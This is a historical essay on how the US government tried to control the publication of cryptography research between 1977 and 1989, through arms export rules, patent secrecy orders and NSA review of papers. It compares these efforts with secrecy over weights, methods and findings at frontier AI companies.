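# Government review of cryptography papers in the 1980s and company secrecy in frontier AI today

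## Two ways a research result is kept secret

A research result can stay secret because the people who have it choose not to share it, or because a government forbids them to share it. In the United States, trade secret law protects the first kind of secrecy, and the government can impose the second through classification and a handful of related powers. Around 1980 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency that makes and breaks codes, asked university researchers to show it their papers on cryptography before publishing them. Those researchers wanted the world to read their work. A government that wants results in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) to stay secret would instead be dealing with companies that already keep most of their methods to themselves for commercial reasons.

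### What cryptography is for

In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), the Stanford researchers Diffie and Hellman described cryptography as the study of mathematical systems for solving two problems, privacy and authentication. Privacy means keeping an eavesdropper from reading a message, and authentication means keeping an outsider from inserting a false message into the channel.

Before public-key cryptography, two people who wanted a private conversation first had to share a secret key by courier or registered mail. A network of n users contains (n² − n)/2 pairs who might want to talk, and each pair needed its own key. For 1,000 users, that meant 499,500 keys.

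Diffie and Hellman proposed public-key cryptography, in which each user puts an enciphering key in a public directory and keeps a separate deciphering key private. Anyone could then encrypt a message to that user, and only that user could read it, provided nobody could feasibly compute the private key from the public one. In 1976 they had no complete system of this kind, but they did have a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key by exchanging messages that anyone could read. Both sides know a prime number p and a number g. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder of g^a after division by p; the other does the same with a secret number b. Each can then compute the remainder of g^(ab), which serves as their shared key. As far as anyone knew, an eavesdropper who saw both messages would have to recover a or b to find the key, which takes an infeasible amount of computing when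 the numbers are large.

Nearly all encryption in use is secure only as far as anyone knows. It holds because breaking it takes too much computation, and a better method of attack can reduce that computation for everybody at once. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's account from the NSA's history centre, describes one such system, the Diffie–Hellman exchange, as the basis for billions of secure banking and commercial transactions on the web.

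### Why the NSA cared

The NSA describes its two missions as signals intelligence, which means collecting foreign communications, and cybersecurity, which includes protecting the systems that matter to US national security. Open research on encryption affects both, because better ciphers help protect American systems but also make foreign communications harder to read.

Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, a paper for a National Academies panel, set out the government's worries. Foreign governments might adopt encryption that the NSA would have difficulty breaking, or learn that their existing codes were weak and replace them. Published work might also expose weaknesses in American codes, which stay in service for decades. Some equipment in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was then working on codes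 meant to last through 2030. Wallerstein also noted that too much secrecy could damage national security, because American business was coming to depend on electronic communications and foreign agents might tamper with its data if it lacked strong encryption.

Another reason for alarm was that the idea of public-key cryptography was already secret. James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson had worked out public-key methods by the early 1970s at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, under the name "non-secret encryption". GCHQ did not disclose this until 1997. According to a declassified NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes, the agency regarded the technique as classified but accepted that Diffie and Hellman had reached it without classified material. In 1979 Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, predicted in an internal journal that the agency's technical lead would shrink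 as others discovered and spread ideas it had thought were its own.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how far these fears came true. Bobby Ray Inman, who became NSA director in 1977, told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users took up the new methods much more slowly than Inman had expected, and that the consequences were less dramatic. Inman was an interested party, and checking his recollection would require intercepted foreign traffic.

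### Who did the work, and who does it now

Until the 1970s, the government did the most advanced cryptography in the United States. In the open field that then grew up, Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and fewer than 100 papers a year. In industry, IBM developed the technology behind the first federal encryption standard, but the papers that worried the NSA came largely from universities such as Stanford and MIT, where people build careers by publishing. When three MIT researchers devised RSA, an early working public-key system, they offered the technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope and received 7,000 requests. A researcher with a breakthrough wants to let people know, as the secrecy expert Steven Aftergood remarked to Corrigan-Gibbs, and is never neutral in an argument about whether to do so.

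Frontier AI is also the work of a small number of organisations, but their incentives favour secrecy. A company that sells access to its models loses some of its lead when a rival learns how it built them, and it can reward its engineers even if their work stays secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) names three such companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and notes that they secure and police themselves.

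Wallerstein doubted that arrangements made for cryptography would suit other sciences, because cryptography was a small field, the agency in charge, the NSA, understood the subject from using it every day, and troublesome papers were rare. Frontier AI also involves few organizations. The NSA's expertise carries over to models that break codes, and VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency able to test the top models for dangerous abilities. Troublesome results are much less certain to be rare in AI, because a general-purpose model can produce them in any field it works in.

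### Six legal instruments

A *trade secret* is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. *Definitions* (2021), in the U.S. Code's federal trade secret chapter, covers formulas, methods, designs and computer code. The owner alone decides whether to keep the information secret and can disclose it at any time. The law applies to people who owe the owner a duty of confidence, such as employees who have signed confidentiality agreements, and to people who obtain the secret through theft, bribery or espionage. It does not apply to anyone who reaches the same result independently or by taking a product apart.

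*Classified information* is information that an authorized government official has ordered protected because its release would harm national security. The executive order *Classified National Security Information* (White House, 2009) gives this authority to the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials to whom they delegate it. They may classify only information that the government owns, controls, produces or has others produce for it. In practice, classification binds the employees, contractors and others to whom the government gives access. Officials may classify information about cryptology, but not basic research "not clearly related to the national security". They also may not classify anything to restrain competition, which is the ordinary purpose of a trade secret. A separate, stricter statute covers nuclear weapons information, which is "Restricted Data" and secret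 from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

An inventor who applies for a patent may receive a *secrecy order*, which forbids disclosure of the invention. The law does not apply to inventors who never file. When the head of a defence agency judges that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must issue the order, even if the government has no stake in the invention. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, an order lasts up to a year, and the agency can have it renewed each year. Orders last longer in wars and declared emergencies. The applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation.

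*Export control* requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technical information go to foreign countries or persons. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes a system in which the State and Commerce Departments kept the lists and issued the licences, and the NSA was a powerful adviser on cryptography. The rules bind anyone who holds a listed item, even without a contract or a security clearance. Americans may share the information among themselves, but officials have applied the rules to open scientific meetings inside the United States, on the theory that a foreigner in the audience makes the talk an export.

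In *prepublication review*, an author submits a manuscript to a government agency before publishing it, and the agency can request or order changes, delay or suppression. The agency's power depends on why the author submitted. A researcher who accepted review as a condition of a contract or grant must undergo it, but authors who sent cryptography papers to the NSA under its voluntary system in the 1980s could ignore its response.

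*Prior restraint* means a government act that stops speech before publication rather than punishing it afterwards. Several of the other instruments can have the same effect. The plainest form is an injunction, an order that a judge may issue at the government's request and that binds the publisher it names. The First Amendment makes such orders hard to get. They can also come too late, since researchers talk about their work long before they print it. Hellman guessed that cryptographers facing a ban would give 100 talks before submitting a paper.

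These instruments leave a gap that includes most of the work at frontier AI companies. Suppose a company makes a discovery with its own money, files no patent application, holds no government contract for the research and tells only its American staff. Trade secret law may protect the discovery for the company's benefit. But none of the other five instruments clearly lets an official order the company to keep it secret, unless the company first gives the government control of the discovery or prepares to share it abroad.

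### Weights, insights and findings

What a frontier AI company holds back falls into three categories, and secrecy works differently for each.

*Model weights* are the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work. Anyone who has them can run the model without understanding how it was made. Weights are stored in large computer files, so a company guards them much as it would a valuable object, by controlling who can reach the files and watching for copying. An outsider will not work out the same numbers by reasoning alone.

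An *algorithmic insight* is an idea about how to build or train a model, and it can spread without any code or weights. An engineer can explain one in conversation or take it to a new employer. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from a federal appeals court, says that facts an employee has only memorised may be trade secrets, so the law can still protect an idea after the employee leaves. But it can be hard to prove that someone used the idea, and if a rival laboratory develops it independently, the first company has no claim.

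Dangerous *findings* are results that a model produces about the world outside the company, such as a flaw in widely used software or a way to attack a cipher. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on one such case. Researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. They disclosed that the weaknesses exist because the remedy is for everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and rests on different mathematics.

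Commercial motives do not reliably predict what a company will do with a finding like that. Knowing how to break a common cipher does not help it sell a better model, and announcing a striking discovery brings prestige. Anthropic had recently published papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, so it was willing to release some of its models' work in this field. This sort of secrecy also cannot last indefinitely. The companies themselves say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there, so any group with a capable enough model could discover them.

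The university cryptography papers of the 1970s resemble the insights and findings of AI research, since they presented new ciphers and attacks on old ones. Nothing in them corresponds to a model's weights, so lessons from that period transfer badly to weights, which a company can lock up as a file.

### Three questions to ask of each case

The effect of a government secrecy order depends on whether the owner of the result meant to publish it. If the owner meant to keep it private, the order changes little at first, though it may stop the owner from publishing after a change of mind. If the owner meant to publish, the order is the only reason the result stays secret. In 1976, GCHQ had no intention of releasing its work on non-secret encryption, while Diffie and Hellman planned to publish the same idea.

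The British mathematicians worked under official secrecy. Nothing comparable applied at Stanford, and by 1982 Diffie had been explaining public-key cryptography in print for six years. That year he took Ellis to a pub in Cheltenham and asked him directly how he had invented the technique. Ellis answered, "That is what you did. Who said I did?"

Enforcing secrecy requires someone who can notice a breach and act on it. An employer can dismiss an employee or sue one who leaves with its secrets, a prosecutor needs a statute that fits the conduct, and an agency that has only made a request depends on goodwill. After the NSA asked AI companies in 2026 to pause their code-breaking research, it began to consider firmer rules. Reuters reporters could not determine which agency would enforce them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

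## Secrecy by order: cryptographers and the law, 1977 to 1987

### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional association whose journal had published *New Directions in Cryptography*. Meyer complained that IEEE groups were publishing and exporting articles on encryption, a subject that federal arms regulations covered. He did not name Hellman, but he listed the journal issues that contained Hellman's articles. He suggested that the association and its authors could face prosecution under laws on arms trafficking, atomic secrets and classified information. The IEEE was due to hold a symposium at Cornell University that October, and Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, had work on the programme. Meyer gave only a home address, and Corrigan-Gibbs credits Deborah Shapley and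 Gina Kolata, reporters at *Science*, with discovering that he worked for the NSA.

Hellman had already asked NSA staff which subjects to avoid so that he could keep out of the agency's way, but they would not tell him. He then turned to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, arguing in a memo that businesses needed encryption in a way they had not in the 1940s, and that weak commercial codes were themselves a threat to national security. Schwartz replied three days before the symposium that neither the executive order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to prevent anyone from publishing unclassified work on cryptography. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 might, if a public talk counted as exporting arms, but a prosecution on that basis might well fail under the First Amendment. Schwartz concluded that the group could legally publish but warned, as Hellman recalls in SciLogs'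 *The Professor vs. the NSA*, that only a court could settle the matter. He told Hellman that Stanford would defend him but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

Schwartz was more worried about the students. They were not Stanford employees, so the university would find it harder to justify paying their legal bills, and a long court case could harm a new PhD more than a tenured professor. Merkle and Pohlig at first wanted to speak anyway, but after talking to their families, they let Hellman present their papers and stood on the stage with him. The IEEE had decided to go ahead with the symposium, and according to Wallerstein the government took no action.

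Many people assumed that the NSA had prompted Meyer to write. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the agency, investigated this and other complaints. It interviewed people at the NSA, the IEEE and elsewhere and read more than 200 pages of documents. In *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), the committee reported that Meyer had written on his own initiative, as an IEEE member, and that no NSA official had prompted him. It also found no government harassment of researchers. The full study was classified, and the short public version omits the evidence for the finding on Meyer.

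The committee did accept that cryptographers had reason to worry. It wrote that federal rules on the subject were so vague that they created an uncertainty "not conducive to creative scholarly work". The NSA and the Justice Department both later agreed with Meyer that the rules covered cryptography papers.

### When a paper counts as an arms export

Meyer was relying on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), under which the State Department licenses exports of weapons and military equipment. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) traces how these rules could apply to mathematics.

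The government's Munitions List included cryptographic devices and "technical data", which the State Department defined as any unclassified information that someone could use, or adapt for use, in designing, making, operating or repairing an item on the list. A paper describing a new cipher met that definition, since an engineer could build the cipher into a device. The department's definition of "export" was also broad enough that a cryptographer needed a licence even to give a talk with foreigners in the room. Anyone who wilfully went ahead without one risked a fine of up to $100,000 and two years in prison.

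An exemption covered information already in print and freely available. It did little for researchers, whose results were not yet in print, and even someone who qualified had to apply for it. If the State Department refused a licence, the applicant could ask the department to review its own decision. The department could stop a publication without first going to court.

In a 1978 case about missile technology sent to a French company, the Ninth Circuit pointed out that the definition of technical data was broad enough to cover the basic principles of the diesel engine, because the Munitions List included military trucks. The court read the rules more narrowly, as covering only data significantly and directly related to specific items on the list. Under that reading, an exporter broke the rules only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient meant to put the data to a prohibited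 use.

The government could use the rules to block papers without prosecuting anybody. Pierce reports that in August 1982 the Departments of State, Commerce and Defense used the threat of ITAR penalties to force more than 100 unclassified papers out of an optical engineering symposium in San Diego. The Cornell speakers had faced a similar threat from one man writing from home, but their papers had gone ahead.

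### The Justice Department's 1978 opinion

While cryptographers wondered whether they could publish, President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked the Justice Department whether restricting their work under ITAR was constitutional. John Harmon, head of the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, replied on 11 May 1978. He concluded that ITAR was unconstitutional insofar as it imposed a prior restraint on the cryptographic ideas of scientists and mathematicians who worked without government money or supervision. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, the objection was that researchers needed a licence before they could publish and the scheme lacked meaningful safeguards.

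But Harmon wrote that requiring cryptographers to submit papers for government review before publication might be constitutional if the requirement came with the necessary procedural safeguards and precise guidelines.

Researchers could not read the opinion for almost two years because Press treated it as confidential advice. It became public in February 1980, when a House subcommittee put it into the record of its hearings. The resulting report, the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), is the fullest official account of the period. According to the report, the NSA's director, Inman, told the subcommittee that he had argued strongly against the opinion, that it did not bind the NSA, and that people hire lawyers to support positions they have already taken.

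The Justice Department held to its view after the missile case, writing that the court's decision helped with blueprints and similar data but did not settle the question of cryptographic ideas. In December 1980 the State Department proposed revised rules. In July 1981 the Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* called the licensing requirement presumptively unconstitutional for people who had no connection to a foreign enterprise and merely had reason to believe that a foreigner might take their data abroad and use it to make arms. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) raised the same objection to a later draft. The government could require a licence from someone helping a foreign firm to develop sensitive technology, but the draft still appeared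 to cover a university lecturer with foreign students, or an engineer discussing theory at home with foreign friends.

So for at least six years the government's own lawyers regarded part of the rules as unconstitutional, while the State Department kept administering them. A legal opinion from within the executive branch did not protect researchers as a court ruling would have. In a later case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, federal district judge Patel held that requiring licences for speech about encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint.

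H. Miles Foy, a lawyer from the same office, told the House subcommittee that the government could use a properly drafted criminal statute to stop a private person from disclosing defence information, if the danger was serious enough. It could sometimes hold people to an agreement they had made with it. In rare cases of grave danger, it could ask a court for an injunction even without a statute. But it might have no remedy against someone who had no agreement with it if there was no statute and no extraordinary danger.

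### George Davida's patent application

The government did have a statute for inventors who applied for patents, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders, with help from a National Science Foundation grant. As was usual at the university, he signed the patent rights over to the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, which filed an application in October 1977.

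On 21 April 1978, about six months later, Davida, one of his graduate students and the foundation each received in the post a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. The order forbade them to disclose the principles of the device to anyone except agents of the US government, under penalty of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It did not state how the device related to national security or how long the secrecy would last, and it did not mention that the law allowed an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Until April 1980, the Patent Office's standard form also did not identify the agency that had requested an order.

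Davida could hardly have obeyed the order completely. He first heard of it by telephone, while several students waiting in his office listened. A department secretary might already have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for a copy, and some of the material was in a grant proposal that strangers had read. He had to give the government the names of people he had sent the report to, which drew colleagues into the affair. He also worried that he might have to prove he was not the source of any leak.

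The university's chancellor wrote to the director of the National Science Foundation for help. Before the director could answer, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* broke the story, and the *New York Times* and then papers across the country picked it up. On 15 June Davida received a one-paragraph document headed "Rescinding Order".

Inman later described the episode to the House subcommittee as a well-meaning attempt to hold a line that others had already crossed. He also said that the question of a secrecy order would not have come up if Davida had published in an academic journal instead. He was right about the Act, which gave the NSA no power over journals, but the agency maintained at the time that the arms export rules covered them. Davida, who later dissented from a plan for voluntary review of cryptography papers, rejected the suggestion that he had put profit before academic freedom. He said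 that most of the money from a patent would have gone to the university to pay for research that would otherwise need government funding.

### The Seattle voice scrambler

Around the time of Davida's order, the NSA obtained another secrecy order on a cheap scrambler that would let people talk by radio or telephone without being overheard. Its inventors, Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller, had applied for a patent on 20 October 1977 and planned to sell the device. Nicolai went to the press and accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980.

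Inman said that his staff had been divided over whether the scrambler was a threat, and that he had to decide quickly. He also said that the inventors' publicity agent had called the NSA on the same day as their lawyer, on the reasoning that an invention the NSA wanted to suppress must be worth buying. In both cases the agency backed down after a public row, so neither Davida nor the Seattle inventors had to win in court, and the law did not change.

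### How the Invention Secrecy Act worked

The 1978 orders were unusual. The Patent Office received 107,409 applications in fiscal 1979, according to figures obtained by the House Committee on Government Operations. Examiners with security clearances checked them against the defence agencies' lists of sensitive technologies and set aside 4,829 for the agencies to inspect. The agencies asked for secrecy orders on 243. Of these, 200 were already marked classified when they arrived, usually because the applicant was a government agency or one of its contractors. The other 43 are the closest available measure of how many orders fell on private inventions.

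By 1980, about 3,500 orders were coming up for renewal each year. Until 1978 they had not needed renewal, because the Act kept orders in force during a national emergency, and the one President Truman declared in 1950 was still legally in effect. When it ended, the agencies had to justify each order again, and they renewed 3,300. Very few concerned cryptography. Inman said that the NSA had seven orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s that he thought still deserved protection.

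An inventor had little chance of overturning a secrecy order. The Patent Office maintained that an order stayed in effect even if the inventor abandoned the application. Three appeals reached the Commerce Department between 1958 and 1980, and the Patent Office rescinded each order before the Secretary had to rule. No court had considered whether an order was justified. Nobody had been prosecuted for violating one either, so judges had never had to decide whether the Act was compatible with the First Amendment.

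Inventors could claim compensation for secrecy orders but rarely received it. They had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders its patent board requested, and the department had denied ten. The largest payments went to big companies, chiefly for the government's use of their inventions. In 1961, for instance, ITT settled a claim over a wartime radar invention for $1 million plus licence fees. Defence agencies reasoned that if the government was an invention's only likely customer and chose not to buy, a secrecy order cost the inventor nothing. Inventors who hoped for other customers had to prove their invention's market value, but the order made it a crime to show those customers the invention.

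David Pelton Moore, a patent attorney and inventor who was 102 when the committee reported, gave it an example. Moore had devised an explosive that used rubber as a binder, and by 1955 he had interested the United Mine Workers in financing its production. After he applied for a patent, the government imposed a secrecy order that lasted from March 1956 to April 1957. Moore said the order ended the deal. He never learned which agency had requested the order.

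All of this applied only to people who had filed for a patent. The House committee thought this unfair to private inventors, who could publish their ideas and give up ownership of them, or seek a patent and risk losing control of them to the government. Inventors could also tell nobody, as the armed forces did with their own best work. In 1937 the Army's Signal Corps judged two inventions by its cryptologist William Friedman so important that it filed no patent applications for them.

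A Navy lawyer made a similar point to Congress in 1950 about an antifouling paint that let warships stay at sea for 18 months instead of six. He said he could hand anyone a barrel of it and defy them to work out the recipe in any reasonable time. But a patent application for the paint would need a secrecy order, because it would be "a book which tells the complete story". An AI company that relies on trade secrecy for a training method has the same reason not to describe it in a patent application.

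### The Shamir order of 1987

In 1987 the Patent Office used the Act against researchers in Israel. Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, had applied with colleagues for an American patent on an identification method based on "zero-knowledge" proofs. These proofs let people show that they know a secret without revealing any of it.

In the simplest version, the user has a secret number s, and everyone knows its square, v, calculated as a remainder after division by a large number n. Nobody can feasibly work back from v to s without knowing the prime factors of n. To prove that she knows s, the user picks a random number r and sends its square, calculated the same way. The checker then tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for r or for r multiplied by s. The checker can verify either answer by squaring it, but learns nothing about s because each answer alone looks like a random number. An impostor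 can prepare for one of the two requests but not both, and so has an even chance of passing each round and less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

A bank card could use this method to identify its owner without revealing anything that a thief could copy. The Patent Office nevertheless issued a secrecy order on the application. The inventors had already presented the work outside the United States, so the order could not make it secret again. The Act punished breaches with a fine and a prison term, which the United States would have had trouble imposing on people living in Israel. It also allowed the Patent Office to treat an application as abandoned if the inventor disclosed its contents, so refusing the patent was the most practical threat against Shamir's group. The Patent Office soon withdrew the order.

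## NSA review of university cryptography papers, 1980 to 1989

The secrecy orders of 1978 generated bad press for the NSA and gave it no lasting control over anyone's research. Inman then tried to persuade academic cryptographers to let the agency read their papers before publication. His first opportunity was with researchers on government grants, which came with conditions.

### Conditions on research grants

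The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, pays for much of the basic research in American universities, and in the 1970s it funded some cryptography. According to Pierce, the NSA tried to stop these grants in 1975, asserting that it alone had the authority to fund research on codes. Wallerstein says the matter began when an NSF grantee asked whether the NSA had such a monopoly. The NSF's lawyers looked for a legal basis for one and found none.

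Two NSA officials visited the NSF in May 1977 to propose closer coordination. An NSF programme officer agreed to send the NSA cryptography proposals for comment, but warned that the NSF would not accept a recommendation against funding unless the NSA gave reasons. The NSF kept the right to fund whatever it chose, so Pierce overstates the effect of this arrangement in concluding that it gave the NSA control of the NSF's cryptography grants. But the NSA could now see proposed research before anyone had carried it out.

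In July and August 1980, Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who had invented RSA with Adi Shamir. The NSA had read both proposals and judged that openly publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security. Inman suggested that the two researchers talk to the NSA about funding instead.

Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, written about two years after these events, describes them from Adleman's point of view. He had already settled a revised budget with the NSF when he learned that it would not fund his cryptography research, for reasons of national security. The NSF would still support his work on chip design and on how hard certain problems in number theory are. Soon afterwards Inman telephoned and offered him NSA funding. The *New York Times* put the dispute on its front page on 27 August. Mathematicians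 worried that the NSA, which unlike the NSF had the power to classify information, might classify research it had funded.

The NSF's acting director, Donald Langenberg, replied in November in letters to *Science* and *Nature*. He wrote that the NSF would keep supporting cryptography while coordinating with the NSA, and that it would tighten its reporting rules. An executive order then in force required agencies that could not classify information to refer any result that might need classifying to an agency that could.

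Adleman got his grant on 9 December 1980, with a new clause in the award letter. The NSF stated that it did not expect its grantees' results to need classification "except in very rare instances", but Adleman had to tell it at once about any material that might. Before publishing or circulating such results, he had to let the NSF review them and wait up to 60 days for a decision. If the government classified the work, he had to help it secure all his related notes and papers. Because the clause applied to circulation, it also covered the technical reports that cryptographers mailed to one another long before journal publication.

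Rivest's university, MIT, objected that this language conflicted with its policy on cryptographic research. MIT also thought the clause unnecessary, because it already sent all of its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment. Under that practice, researchers did not have to wait for the NSA's reply, whereas the clause required them to ask permission. The NSF and MIT eventually agreed on wording, and Rivest received a grant on 25 September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letters.

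President Reagan's executive order on classified information, signed in April 1982, required grantees, among others, to protect any information they believed needed classification. Wallerstein pointed out that this left the first judgement to the researcher. A mathematician without a security clearance would have had to guess what the NSA considered secret, and NSA staff had declined to tell Hellman which subjects to avoid. Pierce mentions one scientist who turned down an NSF grant for fear that the NSA would control the research.

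The NSA began awarding its own unclassified grants in fiscal 1982, as the NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, had suggested in 1978. Landau counted four in all. In July 1981, an NSF advisory subcommittee worried that the NSF's tight budget might make the NSA the dominant source of money for cryptography research, and it recommended that the Commerce Department start funding the research too.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

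Grant conditions could not bind researchers who worked without grants. Inman wanted a system for the whole field, and in a 1979 speech he called for a dialogue with academics. At his request, the American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with NSF funding. Eight of its nine members came from the academic side. Most of the eight were mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, and some were university administrators. The ninth member was Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's general counsel.

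The NSA told the Group that it preferred a voluntary agreement but was also considering a new law. Pierce describes the NSA's draft, which had two versions, one based on review before publication and the other on criminal penalties afterwards. Both would have made it a crime to publish work "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security" without an NSA licence. The draft alluded to some sort of review by judges.

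The Group's members had no good way to test the NSA's claims of harm, because they neither sought nor received security clearances. At first they did not want national security to limit the options they considered, but they eventually accepted as a working hypothesis that some restriction was needed.

They still rejected compulsory review, partly because they had not been able to assess clearly whether secrecy was necessary, which made compulsion hard to justify. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

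Walling, Parker and Wood (1981), researchers at the contract research institute SRI International, studied cryptography policy for the Commerce Department. After talking with more than 60 experts for *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, they concluded that no consensus was possible, partly because many of the facts were secret. Since their study was unclassified, they concentrated on how restrictions would harm civilians. They expected companies and agencies to suffer more losses and disruption from insecure computer systems, and American firms to lose business to foreign competitors with better security. Scientists in neighbouring fields might also avoid ideas too close to cryptography. The researchers advised the government not to use the arms export rules against scientific talks and papers, but they did not try to weigh the harms of restrictions against the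 intelligence that the NSA stood to lose.

### How voluntary review worked

The Study Group approved its plan in January 1981 as a two-year experiment. The NSA would consult the relevant technical societies, then announce which areas of research it wanted to see. An author with a paper in one of those areas could send it to the NSA when submitting it to a journal.

NSA staff would read the manuscript and return it promptly. If they wanted the author to change, cut or delay anything, they would explain why "to the extent feasible". That qualification was necessary because a full explanation might disclose the secret the NSA was trying to protect. It meant that an author might have to decide whether to withhold a result without knowing what harm it could do.

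An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a five-member committee, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Landau adds that members would hold high-level clearances, which would let them hear the reasons that the author could not. The committee's view would not bind the NSA or the author. Authors and publishers were free to stay out of the system or to refuse any change.

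The American Mathematical Society agreed to publicise the NSA's request without endorsing it. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computer science, encouraged authors to submit their papers to the NSA but did not ask whether they had.

### Davida's dissent and the NSA's complaints

George Davida, whose cipher device the NSA had tried to keep secret in 1978, was the only member of the Group to vote against the plan. He wrote a minority report opposing any restraint on the research. One of his arguments was that reviewers would have to separate basic research from knowledge that someone could apply directly to a real code system, and the two are hard to tell apart in cryptography. The RSA system, for instance, is secure only as long as nobody finds a fast way to factor large numbers, so a paper in pure number theory could matter to the NSA as much as the design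 of a cipher machine.

Davida also doubted that the government had the legal power to restrict such papers, citing the Justice Department's 1978 opinion on the arms export rules. He feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the Group's report as evidence that controls were needed. He thought the public gained more from open research than the NSA lost. He suggested that the agency do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others."

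The NSF's advisory subcommittee was nearly as critical. It called prepublication review unnecessary and unprecedented, and predicted that review would make American scientists less able and less willing to stay at the forefront of civilian cryptography. It judged that cryptography threatened national security no more than many other areas of basic research did. The difference was that a single government agency had controlled the subject for almost thirty years and was used to doing so.

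The NSA was not satisfied either. Like Davida, it worried about the precedent, though presumably for the opposite reason, that a voluntary system might make a stricter one harder to obtain later. It also disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals, because editors sent submissions to outside referees and several people might have a copy before the NSA finished reading.

According to Wallerstein, the NSA worried most about a "blockbuster", a paper so far ahead of existing knowledge that it could do serious damage by itself. A review system that relies on goodwill can miss some papers, which may not matter for routine results but would matter a great deal for a blockbuster. A researcher with such a result would also have the strongest reasons to publish it quickly. The NSA expected the danger to grow as commercial demand drew more people into the field.

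*New Directions in Cryptography* and the RSA paper were already in print, so in one sense the fear came too late. Sean (2015) quotes Inman as later saying that he would have done better to ask how soon the researchers could make their systems available, in *An Early History of the Crypto Wars*, a post on a computer security company's blog.

### What the reviews produced

Wallerstein reported in 1982 that the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the new procedure. It decided that two of them had implications for national security, and it reached an agreement on each that satisfied everyone involved. Landau, writing around the same time or a little later, reported 35 papers and "minor changes" to two. Neither writer explains how the NSA counted papers, so the difference between the totals is hard to explain. In both accounts, reviewers rarely objected, and when they did, they and the authors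 reached an agreement.

NSA spokeswoman Cynthia Beck told the *New York Times* that the agency approved about 93 percent of the academic and corporate papers it received (Markoff 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). That implies objections to roughly one paper in 14, compared with one in 23 on Wallerstein's figures and one in 18 on Landau's. Because the early count included only two objections, the difference could easily be due to chance. Beck did not give a total, so it is unclear whether researchers were sending more or fewer papers than before.

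In 1984, Pierce had already declared that the voluntary system "has failed". He relied heavily on *The Puzzle Palace*, James Bamford's 1982 book about the NSA. Bamford wrote that the researchers whose help the Study Group had hoped for were effectively ignoring its proposal. Pierce added that many cryptographers resented the idea of NSA censorship. He also cited Bamford's report that the agency was threatening to enforce restrictive laws because so few people were cooperating.

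Researchers did not ignore the review system in its early years, when the NSA received dozens of papers from a small field. Wallerstein put the field's output at fewer than 100 papers a year, or fewer than 200 in the two years after the Group approved its plan. On that basis, the NSA saw at least a sixth of them by Landau's count and nearly a quarter by Wallerstein's. The true share was probably higher, because the NSA's director did not write to the American Mathematical Society to set out the agency's procedures until April 1982. Some of the papers the NSA received may have come from places like MIT that had already been sending it their work. Markoff found in 1989 that many universities and corporate research departments still cooperated with the review system, although some mathematicians refused on principle.

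Pierce's stronger point was that the system could not guarantee review of every paper, which is what the NSA had asked for. Nobody outside the agency could tell what was in the papers it never saw. Foreign researchers were under no pressure to submit anything, and American restrictions would not have stopped them from working on the same problems. The statistics do not show whether the system would have caught the blockbuster, if that was its purpose.

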